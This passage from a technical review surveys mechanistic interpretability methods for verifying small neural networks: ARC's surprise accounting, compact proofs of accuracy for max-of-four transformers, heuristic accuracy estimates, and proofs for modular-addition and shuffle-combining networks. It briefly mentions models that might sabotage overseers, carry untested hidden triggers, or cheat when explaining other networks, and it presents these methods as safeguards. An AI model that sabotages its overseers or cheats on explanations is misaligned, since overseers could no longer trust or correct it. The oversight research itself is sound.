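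The same reasoning applies to case-by-case explanations of a network's behaviour, which are acceptable only if they take no more bits than training could have put into the network. ARC accepts such an explanation for a trained network with ten parameters. It would not accept one for a much deeper network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon far exceed the number of bits in the weights.

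### What the price of a gate depends on

One reader of the proposal asked why noticing the final OR gate counts as only 1 bit, since specifying which of the circuit's 15 AND and OR gates is meant should take another log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits. Hilton replied that the 1-bit figure comes from a reference class in which each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each gate input is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. He called this choice of reference class somewhat arbitrary and said that the arbitrariness was one obstacle to making surprise accounting formal.

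Changing the class changes the numbers considerably. Suppose that each gate could also have been an exclusive-or, which outputs TRUE if exactly one of its inputs is TRUE. Noticing that the final gate is an OR then adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Two gates in a pair now have nine possible combinations, two of which are one AND and one OR, so each of the seven pairs adds about 2.2 bits. The complete explanation comes to 31.8 bits instead of 23, although neither the circuit nor the explanation has changed. The choices Hilton fixed also come to 31.8 bits when counted in the new class, so the two sides of the stopping rule still match. This match depends on measuring both sides against the same class, and it isn't clear how to do that for a neural network.

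A class can also greatly reduce the number of bits needed to specify the pattern. If one circuit in 100 in an engineer's collection consists of a random half and its negated copy, specifying that a circuit is of this type takes only about 6.6 bits. That figure reflects how the engineer makes circuits, which is information missing from a class in which every gate is an independent coin toss.

Minimum description length has the same difficulty. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that the length of a hypothesis is undefined until someone designs a code for hypotheses. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* describes an "ideal" version that removes the dependence on a particular code by using Kolmogorov complexity, which no general procedure can compute.

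ARC has looked for ways to avoid relying on a single fixed reference class. Hilton wants to allow explanations that combine several classes, and perhaps some that rest on subjective judgements without precise probabilities. He concedes that this leaves much of the accounting ambiguous or informal. Christiano and colleagues study the related question of what makes a heuristic estimate reasonable, and try two approaches. One is to require that the errors average out to zero over some distribution of problems. But someone has to choose that distribution, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. The requirement can also be very hard to meet. For one kind of estimation problem, they show that even a simple type of accurate estimator is as hard to compute as a family of counting problems with no known fast method.

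The other approach uses consistency rules and needs no distribution. For example, an estimator shouldn't be able to predict whether a further argument will raise or lower its estimate, since it could have made that change already. But an algorithm might satisfy this rule trivially, by treating questions about its own estimates as a special case.

More recently, an ARC researcher writing in a personal capacity has suggested describing an unusual network as a typical member of some other class. Hilton's circuit is very unusual among random circuits but typical of circuits whose bottom half negates the top. The explanation would be a description of this narrower class, measured by its length. The researcher calls ARC's thinking in this area half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

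### Explaining a claim that may be false

The circuit example starts from a known fact, because anyone can run the circuit on all 256 inputs. A safety team instead starts with a claim it hopes is true, such as that a model never sabotages its overseers, and can't test every input. Another reader asked where the method should start in such a case.

Hilton proposed starting from a weaker claim that sampling can support, finding the explanation of it with the lowest total surprise, and then seeing what else that explanation implies. For the circuit, he expected the 23-bit explanation to remain the best one for the claim that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs. That claim requires at least 254 TRUE outputs out of 256, and its total surprise is about 241 bits with no explanation, or about 95 with only the final OR gate. Both are far above 23 bits, which supports his expectation. The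 23-bit explanation also shows that the output is TRUE on the remaining inputs, which the researcher may never have tested.

This works well because the complete explanation of the circuit is also a proof. If an explanation gives only a best guess, anything it implies about untested inputs is also a guess, and a hidden trigger that never occurred in the sample adds nothing to the total surprise. Hilton also suggested first finding an explanation of the model's overall loss, which should capture much of how the model works, and then adapting it to the rare event. ARC was also considering objectives other than surprise accounting for such events.

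Starting from samples makes the method look even more like ordinary model selection, in which a statistician picks the simplest model that fits the data. When asked about this, Hilton replied that the two share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE, or, if gates were required, it could select *x*₁ OR NOT *x*₁. Either circuit would describe the outputs very well but contain no information about the 15 gates Hilton used. In surprise accounting, those gates are given and the task is to explain why they produce this behaviour. This is an advantage for safety, because a simple model fitted to the outputs would fit equally well if the original had a trigger that no one had tested.

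### How many inputs to count

The surprise of the behaviour is a sum over inputs, so it grows with the number of inputs counted, while the surprise of the explanation stays the same. ARC counts all 256 inputs of the circuit. If a researcher had tested only some of them and found TRUE every time, the four explanations would have these totals, in bits:

| Inputs counted | No explanation | Final OR gate | Final OR gate and NOT gates | Complete explanation |
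|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.15 | 19.56 | 23 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.75 | 33.81 | 23 |
| 100 | 100 | 42.50 | 51.61 | 23 |
| 256 | 256 | 107.25 | 107.17 | 23 |

For a dataset of 2 to 53 inputs, the best explanation by this measure is that the final gate is an OR, which is true but doesn't explain why the output is never FALSE. This is normal in statistics, where a small dataset rarely justifies a complicated model. But a statistician's dataset usually has a fixed size, whereas anyone with a copy of a neural network can run it on as many inputs as they like.

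The number of inputs counted matters even more for the stopping rule, because the target, the bits of optimization, doesn't depend on it. After 20 tests of the circuit, an empty explanation has a total surprise of 20 bits, which is already below the target of 23. With a language model the opposite problem is more likely, because even a tiny amount of surprise on each input will exceed any fixed target once enough inputs are counted. Neither ARC's proposal nor *AlgZoo* settles how many inputs to count. The proposal can use every input because the circuit has only 256, and Hilton suggested sampling for larger models but didn't give a sample size.

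## Proof length tested on a transformer that finds the largest number

A proof about a network's accuracy covers every input, so there is no need to decide how many to count. Its length doesn't depend on a reference class either, since anyone can measure it by counting the operations a computer performs while checking the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced compact proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* and tried them on an easy task. They trained small networks, worked out how they found their answers, and wrote proofs of their accuracy that used different amounts of this understanding. ARC funded the project and published its proposal for surprise accounting alongside the paper.

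### The task and the networks' method

The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the correct output is the largest. This gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The team used four numbers because checking every input becomes infeasible with five. It trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Each training run used 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5% of the total, and took under an hour of processor time. On average, the networks get 99.92% of all inputs right.

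Each network is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, in nearly the simplest possible form. It has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. The network represents each input number as a list of 32 values and adds a second list for the number's position. The head then gives each of the four positions a score that depends on what is in the last position. The softmax function turns these scores into shares of attention by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head mixes information from the four positions in these proportions. The network adds the mixture to the last position's list, converts the result into a score for each of the 64 possible answers, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

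Because the network has so few parts, one can multiply its weight matrices together in advance and describe it completely with five tables. The attention table gives the attention score of each number for each possible last number. The copying table shows how attending to a number changes the scores of the 64 answers. The direct table shows how the last number affects those scores without going through the attention head. Two much smaller tables give the effects of position.

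The attention table is very regular. Whatever the last number is, the score rises by about 1.24 each time the number attended to increases by 1. Since *e* to the power of 1.24 is about 3.4, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the input 3, 9, 10, 7, the 10 would get about 76% of the attention, the 9 about 22% and the 7 about 2%.

The copying table is also simple. Attending to a number raises that number's score more than any other number's. This fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of numbers that small. Position and the direct table hardly matter. When the researchers set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%.

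The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Summary statistics for all 151 networks fit this account, and most researchers would probably consider it a complete explanation. The proofs test how much of the networks' accuracy follows from it.

### How the proofs work

Each proof combines a program that computes a number from a network's weights with a pen-and-paper argument that, for any network with this architecture, the number never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network. The same program works for all 151 networks, and a network that used a different method would get a low but still valid bound.

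The researchers don't count the argument on paper when they measure a proof's length, because it is much shorter than even the list of weights. They leave one gap, which is that the argument applies to exact numbers, whereas computers round. They expect existing techniques to be able to bound the difference.

The researchers wrote 102 programs. The simplest, brute force, runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and uses no knowledge of how the network works.

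A researcher who knows nothing about a network can still write a proof shorter than brute force. Jason Gross explained to Daniel Filan in episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that running the network on half of the inputs can establish an accuracy of about 50%, and running it on none establishes 0%. On a plot of proven accuracy against proof length, these proofs lie along a straight line between the empty proof and brute force. A proof above the line must exploit some structure in the network.

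The cubic proof lies far above it. It relies on the head's output being a weighted average, which is never worse than the worst of the values averaged. For the input 40, 12, 25, 8, Gross and colleagues prove that the network is right if it is right about every simpler input made from the same numbers that keeps 40 as the maximum and 8 in last place and includes at most one other number. These simpler inputs include 40, 12, 12, 8 and 40, 25, 25, 8, so the program never has to check 12 and 25 together.

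There are only 87,360 ways to choose a maximum, a last number no larger than it, and a third number below the maximum. The program also doesn't track the order of the first three numbers and assumes the worst one. It computes the five tables once and then looks up values, so it takes about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), four million times fewer than brute force. On average it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. Most of the missing 4.6 percentage points come from inputs that the network gets right but the program can't certify because of these simplifications.

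The proof is called cubic because doubling the range of numbers multiplies the work by about eight. The length of the input has much less effect. The team also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy.

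### Assuming the worst about the remaining parts

Any proof shorter than brute force must account for parts of the computation without examining them in full. Causal scrubbing replaces such parts with values from randomly chosen inputs. A proof has to hold for every input, so it replaces them with the values that would most reduce the network's performance, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. For example, an exact program would add the direct effect of the last number separately for every combination of maximum and last number. A shorter program finds the most harmful direct effect that any last number could have and uses it in every case.

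The sub-cubic proofs do this much more often, because going through every combination of three numbers would take too many steps. They therefore need the researchers' understanding of attention. If a network attended fully to a number below the maximum, this could favour a wrong answer by about 43 points, while attending to the maximum usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7. A number one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, so its effect is still around 13 points. For a number four below, the effect is only about 0.3 points.

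The program therefore uses a gap, usually between 1 and 5. It treats all numbers at least this far below the maximum as interchangeable and assumes that each has the worst effect possible for any of them. It counts an input as wrong if some other number falls inside the gap, which happens for about 6.9% of inputs in the network the team examined most closely. The simplest way to find suitable gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but the proof only has to list the gaps and verify that they work.

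Assuming the worst case for each part separately can produce a combination that never occurs. The "mean+diff" trick reduces this problem. In the following invented example, the network is correct if the sum of two effects is above zero. One effect depends on *x* and *y*, the other on *y* and *z*, and the program can only handle two variables at a time.

| Invented example | *y* is low | *y* is high |
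|---|---|---|
| First effect, depending on *x* | 12 or 13 | 2 or 3 |
| Second effect, depending on *z* | −10 or −9 | 0 or 2 |
| Average of the second effect | −9.5 | 1 |

The lowest possible sum is 2, so the network is always right. But a program that takes the lowest value of each effect separately gets 2 − 10 = −8, which can't certify this. These two values can't occur together, because the 2 requires a high *y* and the −10 a low one. With the trick, the program first adds the average of the second effect to the first effect, which gives at least 12 − 9.5 = 2.5. It then subtracts 1, the furthest the second effect falls below its average. The resulting bound of 1.5 is slightly below the true minimum, but it is still positive, so it proves that the network is always right.

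The trick works well when an effect varies a lot with one variable and only a little with another, so a researcher has to know which variables matter. In the sub-cubic proof, it doubles the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the operation counts and the last column rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
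|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the trick | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simplified attention table | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Quadratic attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The last two proofs also shorten the work of checking the attention table. In the quadratic version, this work grows only in proportion to the number of weights in the matrices. The proof's total work still grows faster than that, because nobody found a comparable shortcut for the copying table. The attention shortcut saves almost nothing on a network this small, so the quadratic proof takes about as many operations as the sub-cubic one, and its bound is much looser.

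### Whether shorter proofs contain more understanding

The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is an attempt to measure understanding directly. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. Brute force assumes nothing, so it needs 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values (about a billion). The cubic proof assumes that the five tables determine all of the network's behaviour. Three of them have 64 × 64 entries and two have 64 × 4, for a total of 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴.

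That total is larger than the number of weights in the network. The tables are products of smaller matrices, so their entries can't vary independently. The measure ignores this, so it doesn't count free parameters in the sense that surprise accounting would require. Gross and colleagues report a suggestive correlation between shorter proofs and fewer unexplained dimensions, but much of it seems to come from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and everything else. Among the shorter proofs, the one with the simplified attention table leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the sub-cubic proof but takes more operations.

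Better evidence comes from running one program on many networks. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the attention table with its single strongest pattern, in which the score depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. This pattern is on average 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies between networks. A higher ratio means the simplified table is closer to the real one. The proof length stays the same, so any improvement in the bound must come from the network.

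The bounds were tighter for networks with higher ratios. In the variant with the clearest trend, the guaranteed share of the true accuracy rose by about 2 percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. In the experiments with longer inputs, one of which also used a wider range of numbers, it accounted for 22% to 42%. This is moderate support for the idea that proofs can be used to grade explanations, because most of the variation has other causes.

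Across different programs, the relationship reverses, and programs that use more understanding prove worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. They attribute it to compression, because a shorter account of a network usually leaves something out, even when what it keeps is well chosen, and every omission in a proof lowers the bound.

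The proofs can also leave out facts that a person would consider part of the explanation. In the main pattern in the attention table, the score increases by nearly the same amount at each step. None of the proofs required this fact, and Gross and colleagues note that an automated search for compact proofs therefore couldn't be expected to find it. They also acknowledge that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

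### Structureless noise

The bounds get worse mainly because of small parts of the computation in which nobody can find a pattern. Gross and colleagues examined these parts in one network, where the attention table is the product of four matrices. They removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and multiplied what remained. The resulting noise can change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. One step up in the number attended to changes the score by about 7 on the same scale (the 1.24 above, before the network divides the scores by √32), so the noise is too small to reverse the order of even two neighbouring numbers.

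Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out all four matrices, a step that a shorter proof must skip. The methods that take less computation give much larger bounds.

| Method | Bound on the noise | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some and bound the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Bound the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 | 14 |
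| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 391 |

The last bound is useless, because the numbers in the task are never more than 63 steps apart.

Bounds grow this quickly because a proof can't assume that errors with opposite signs will cancel, even though they tend to. If a network adds up 32 errors, each randomly +1 or −1, the total is typically around √32, or about 6, but could be as large as 32. Multiplying four 32×32 matrices nests such sums three deep. If all the matrix entries are randomly +1 or −1, an entry of the product is typically around 181 but could be as large as 32,768. The worst case is then 181 times the typical size, up from about 6 times for a single sum, and each further matrix would multiply this ratio by nearly 6.

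A crude bound can ruin a proof even when the part it covers, such as the direct table, has very little effect on the networks' answers. When the researchers bounded the table's noise with one of the methods that take little compute, the guaranteed accuracy dropped to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

It might be possible to find a reason why the noise doesn't build up and put it into the proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason, because random errors also don't build up in untrained networks. In the 2024 slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Gross asks whether anyone even wants an explanation of small noise and says that most other interpretability work glosses over it.

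### A frontier with no pass mark

These results give a frontier between proof length and tightness, along which a tighter bound requires a longer proof. Compact proofs meet several of the requirements for a threshold better than loss recovered does. Tightness has a natural scale, from a vacuous bound of 0% to the true accuracy, and doesn't depend on how a researcher chose to damage the network. An empty explanation gives no useful bound, and a wrong one gives a poor bound instead of a misleading score.

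But the experiment doesn't establish which point on the frontier is sufficient. Its only natural standard is the straight line of proofs without understanding, which is far too easy to beat. By the paper's estimates, the cubic proof uses about as many operations as running the network on four inputs, and the quadratic proof uses fewer than running it on one. Both guarantees are far above the line, although the cubic proof's is 95.3% and the quadratic proof's is 31.6%.

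To set any higher standard, someone would have to decide how many extra operations a percentage point of accuracy is worth, and the experiment doesn't determine that. A rule such as "the shortest proof that guarantees 95%" still requires someone to choose the 95%.

A low bound may mean that the explanation has missed something important, or that the explanation is right but the noise is hard to bound. For these networks, the second reading is mostly correct. The researchers know this because they could also run the networks on every input, which they couldn't do with a larger network.

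The proof programs divide the inputs into cases, bound the network's performance on each and then combine the results, so one can give more weight to the cases that matter most or ask for a guarantee that the network never fails on them. Gross told Filan that this requires no change to the proof strategy, though the bounds may be much worse.

He also said that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and became a way of measuring explanations because proofs are so hard to get. One use he has in mind is automated interpretability, where a language model explains another network and it is hard to know whether the explanation is right. Asking the system for a short proof with a tight bound would make it harder to cheat. This only requires comparing explanations, so it can work without a threshold for what counts as good enough.

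### Estimating the accuracy instead of bounding it

An estimate doesn't have to assume the worst about noise. For a problem with unknown relationships between its parts, people often assume that the parts are unrelated. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state this as a default rule for two quantities *X* and *Y*. In the absence of specific information about their correlation, one estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages:

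E[*XY*] = E[*X*] E[*Y*]

They call this the presumption of independence. The resulting estimate is open to revision if someone points out a correlation.

Revising an estimate can change it enormously. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of counting Sudoku grids, in which each of nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit once. Treating these 27 conditions as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 grids, which must be wrong because valid grids exist. Exactly counting the ways to fill the boxes, and treating only the row and column conditions as independent, raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹.

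While visiting ARC, Gabriel Wu had already applied the same rule to networks of the kind that Gross's team studied. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) describes a calculation that estimates a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on any input. Wu's network has the same architecture as that of Gross's team but finds the largest of ten different numbers. He measures "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer, instead of how often that answer has the highest score.

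Wu represents each uncertain quantity by ten values, the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To show how he combines such quantities, here is an invented example with two values instead of ten. One quantity is 1 or 3 and another is 0 or 10, all with equal chances. If they are independent, their sum is equally likely to be 1, 3, 11 or 13. Averaging the lower two and the upper two gives 2 and 12, which represent the sum. A proof of a lower bound would have to use the smallest possible sum, 1.

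The calculation handles each possible maximum separately. It starts by computing the distributions of the attention scores from the weights, which is exact apart from rounding the scores into ten values. It then computes the share of attention that the maximum receives, which depends on all ten scores together. Here Wu first treats the scores of the other nine numbers as independent random draws.

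Next, Wu estimates the score of each of the 64 answers, which is the sum of contributions from the maximum, the other numbers, the last number directly and the last number's position. He treats these as independent too, even though the last number affects several of them. He then converts the scores into the probability of the right answer and averages over all possible maximums. According to ARC, this roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds.

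For a thoroughly trained network, the estimate was 0.99992 and the true soft accuracy was 0.99990. The cubic proof guarantees an average accuracy of 91.4% for networks that find the largest of ten numbers. The networks and measures differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much of the gap between proven and true accuracy comes from assuming the worst case.

The agreement is weaker for the network's failures. Wu's estimate implies an average probability of 0.00008 for wrong answers, a fifth below the true figure of 0.00010. He also tested the method on 100 less accurate networks, made by adding random noise to every weight of the trained one. His estimates for these were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. They consistently fell when he used more than ten values per quantity, so using only ten may account for some of the error. Wu argues that he had little opportunity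 to tune the method, because it has few adjustable parts and he didn't use its performance to decide how to change it.

Wu didn't calculate the total surprise of his explanation, but he strongly suspects that it exceeds the limit set by ARC's stopping rule. He takes that limit to correspond roughly to the number of parameters in the network, or less if the behaviour is insensitive to their exact values. If he is right, an explanation can predict a network's accuracy almost perfectly and still fail ARC's test of full understanding.

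An estimate is also less permanent than a proof. The cubic proof's 95.3% will remain true whatever anyone discovers about the networks, but Wu's estimate holds only as long as the quantities he treated as independent have no important connection. If several of them tended to be unfavourable on the same inputs, the network would fail more often than he predicted. Nothing in the calculation would reveal this until someone pointed out the connection, which is a serious weakness in a safety case.

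### The dispute over whether proofs can scale

ARC accepts this weakness because it considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. It is also generally hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, although there is no known reason to expect anything else. ARC would instead assume that there is no further structure and rely on a thorough search to find any that exists. In a later research update, ARC describes tight proofs about interesting behaviour of large networks as out of reach.

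In the essay *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, a researcher who spent about three months at ARC admires the people and much of their work but rejects the agenda behind ARC's alternative. The main complaint is that ARC wants a single language that seamlessly combines statistical assumptions and chains of logic, while the case for the agenda relies on more modest ideas. Wu's calculation doesn't settle this, because the network had one layer and a person chose which quantities to treat as independent.

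Gross is more optimistic about proofs. He told Filan that he hadn't yet met anything that looked like a "fundamental total obstacle" to scaling them up. He distinguishes noise that does nothing anywhere in the network from noise from circuits that are useful elsewhere. He was advising projects that try to suppress the first kind by training the network further, so that a proof has less to bound. Developers can't remove useful circuits in the same way, so he suggests arranging them systematically, which would allow a short calculation to show how little they interfere with one another. At present they may interfere very little by chance, but confirming this means comparing every pair.

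The existing evidence favours ARC's view of networks as they come out of training. Four matrices in a single layer were enough to turn noise of 1.85 into a bound of 97, and large language models have dozens of layers, with nonlinear parts that these small networks lack. The success with 20 numbers shows that a proof can cover an enormous number of inputs, but not that proofs can work for networks with many layers. Gross's proposals avoid part of this problem by changing the network, so a developer would have to retrain or rearrange a model to make it provable and accept any resulting loss of performance.

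## Proofs for networks that do modular addition and group multiplication

The networks that find the largest number lack the large set of neurons that ordinary language models have in every layer to process the output of the attention heads. Each of these neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The simplest such function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

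Putting ReLU between two matrices makes proofs much harder. Gross and colleagues could multiply their networks' matrices together in advance and reduce everything to five tables. That no longer works with ReLU, because different inputs switch on different neurons. In 2024, two teams that both included Jason Gross tried to write short proofs for small networks with one layer of ReLU neurons.

### Addition on a clock face

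Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is addition modulo 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add modulo 59, as if on a clock with 59 hours. The networks correctly add all 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers. Each is a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. The attention heads always give the two numbers equal weight, so the neurons do most of the computation.

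Other researchers had already worked out much of how these networks add. Neel Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained on modular addition place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues then distinguished two ways of adding on the circle. The "clock" method adds the angles of the two numbers, while the "pizza" method averages their two points and doubles the angle of the result. Zhong's team found the pizza method in networks with constant attention.

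Suppose a network uses the pizza method to add 11 and 3 on a 12-hour clock. The midpoint of the straight line between 11 and 3 lies in the direction of 1 o'clock. Doubling 1 gives 2, which is correct because 11 + 3 = 14, or 2 o'clock. The ordinary average of 11 and 3 is 7, which is directly opposite 1 on the clock, but doubling 7 also gives 14.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 3 and 9, because the halfway point is the centre and has no direction. The networks get round this by using several circles at once, usually between three and five. On a circle with frequency 12, for example, each number is 12/59 of a turn from the one before. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. For each circle, the pizza method gives a possible answer *c* to the sum of *a* and *b* a score proportional to

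|cos(*k*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *k* is the frequency times 2π/59. The second factor is largest when *c* is the right answer. The first factor shrinks towards 0 as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle.

None of this explains how the neurons double an angle. Zhong's team had run every pair of numbers through the neurons to confirm that they do. Yip and colleagues don't count this check as an explanation of the neurons, because it amounts to a lookup table and takes as long as brute force.

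### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip's team found that nearly every neuron works mainly on one circle and that two angles describe what it does there. The input phase, φ, determines which sums activate the neuron most, and the output phase determines which answers it favours. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, and the input phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. A neuron's contribution to the score of answer *c* is therefore roughly its weight times

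ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] × cos(*kc* + 2φ)

With infinitely many neurons, spread evenly over all phases, the sum of these contributions would become an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*kc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, which is the same for every neuron on the circle. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral in the way schoolchildren approximate the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its weight is the width, and the height is that of the curve at the neuron's phase.

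This reading makes a short proof possible. Whatever *a*, *b* and *c* are, the curve is never steeper than 2, so the gap between the curve and the top of a rectangle is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up the largest possible gaps, plus a small allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double, gives an error bound that holds for every input and answer. A program can compute this bound from the list of neurons without running the network.

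The table gives the results for the four circles of the network that the team examined most closely. The errors are relative to the average size of the integral, so a bound of 1 would be vacuous, because assuming that the integral is 0 would do equally well.

| Frequency of the circle | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error, from trying every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
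| Proved bound on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The bounds are more than ten times the actual errors, mainly because the rectangles are uneven. On the circle with frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. The rectangles cover too much in some places and too little in others, and these errors partly cancel. The team found no quick way to calculate how much they cancel, so the proof has to assume the worst case, as it does with structureless noise.

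The bounds also cover only half of each neuron's output. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and the team bounded only the |*x*|/2 part. The *x*/2 part integrates to 0, and because it is linear, a program can handle it with tables. This split is reasonable, but the bound's success partly depends on it. The paper's appendix also bounds the whole ReLU. Those bounds, divided by the average size of the integral, are about 1.3 for frequency 12, which is vacuous, and between 0.8 and 0.95 for the other three frequencies.

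The explanation fits most of the other networks. The team trained 151 networks in total, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. These 100 networks have 358 circles in total. The actual errors were below 0.1 on 82% of the circles, and for those circles the median bound was about 47% of the size of the integral.

A bound can also be useful when the explanation behind it is missing something important. The pizza formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the network's scores. Leaving out the factor that depends on *a* − *b*, as in the clock method, raised this to 98%. The cause was a weaker signal in the same neurons, from a circle with twice the frequency. It helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza method is weakest. The signal is part of how the network adds, but finding it did not change the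 bounds in the table.

Unlike the proofs by Gross's team, these bounds don't guarantee any level of accuracy for the network, because they leave out this weaker signal and several smaller terms, such as the contribution of the path by which information bypasses the neurons. Yip and colleagues list a bound that includes every term as future work, along with a fast check of the whole network.

### Linear time as a target

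Yip's team aimed for a check that takes linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The 512 neurons in each network read 128 values each, so running all 3,481 input pairs through them takes about 512 × 128 × 3,481 ≈ 228 million multiplications. The team's target was the number of parameters plus the number of inputs, or about 69,000 steps. Both figures ignore constant factors, but the first is more than a thousand times the second.

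Yip and colleagues call linear time the information-theoretic limit. If a program never reads some of the weights, it generally can't rule out that one of them ruins the network's answers. A useful proof therefore requires reading every weight, which takes time linear in the number of weights.

This is the least arbitrary number researchers have proposed so far for how short an account of a network should be, and reaching it is a good reason to stop shortening the proof. But it sets a standard only for length. For tightness, the team required only a relative error below 1, so a nearly useless bound with a relative error of 0.99 would pass.

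The target is also very hard to meet for a network of any size. Running a network once uses each weight about once, so a linear-time proof has to cover every possible input with roughly the computation needed to run the network on a few. Gross's team came close with its quadratic proof, but the guarantee fell to 31.6%. The argument about reading the weights doesn't imply that a tight proof of this length exists for a given network. Linear time is therefore only a lower limit on the length of useful proofs, and someone whose proof takes longer can't tell whether the explanation was poor or the target was impossible.

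### Shuffles of five objects

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, counting the one that leaves them where they are. Doing one rearrangement after another gives one of the same 120, and each can be undone by one of the 120. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group. The order usually matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two letters and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. The hours on a clock also form a group under addition, and there the order never matters.

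Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, trained 100 networks to combine such shuffles. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who estimated accuracy from a network's weights.) Each network receives two of the 120 shuffles and has to output the one they produce together, so there are 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. Each of its 128 neurons stores one number for every first shuffle and another for every second shuffle. The neuron adds the two numbers for its input, applies ReLU, and uses the result to raise or lower the scores of the 120 answers.

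One of two earlier explanations of these networks came from Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, who argued in 2023 that the networks represent shuffles of objects as rotations and reflections of a shape. For three objects, the shape can be an equilateral triangle with one object at each corner. For four it can be a tetrahedron, and for five a similar shape in four dimensions. A matrix can describe each rotation or reflection, and multiplying two matrices combines the shuffles. On this account, each neuron works with one basic way of representing the shuffles as matrices (an irreducible representation), the neurons multiply the two matrices, and the network chooses the answer that matches the product. The account doesn't explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

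Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task in 2024 and argued that the networks use a process of elimination. Each neuron sorts the shuffles into classes, called cosets, and stores the same number for every shuffle in a class. For example, a neuron's two stored numbers might cancel out when the combined shuffle moves the second object to the fifth place. Otherwise, the neuron becomes active and favours all the answers that don't make that move. Together, enough neurons like this rule out every answer except the right one.

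These accounts fit Ayonrinde and Jaburi's description of two teams that reached contradictory explanations of one model. Both accounts are partly true, because all the networks Wu and colleagues examined have both patterns in their weights. But neither specifies how the neurons work together.

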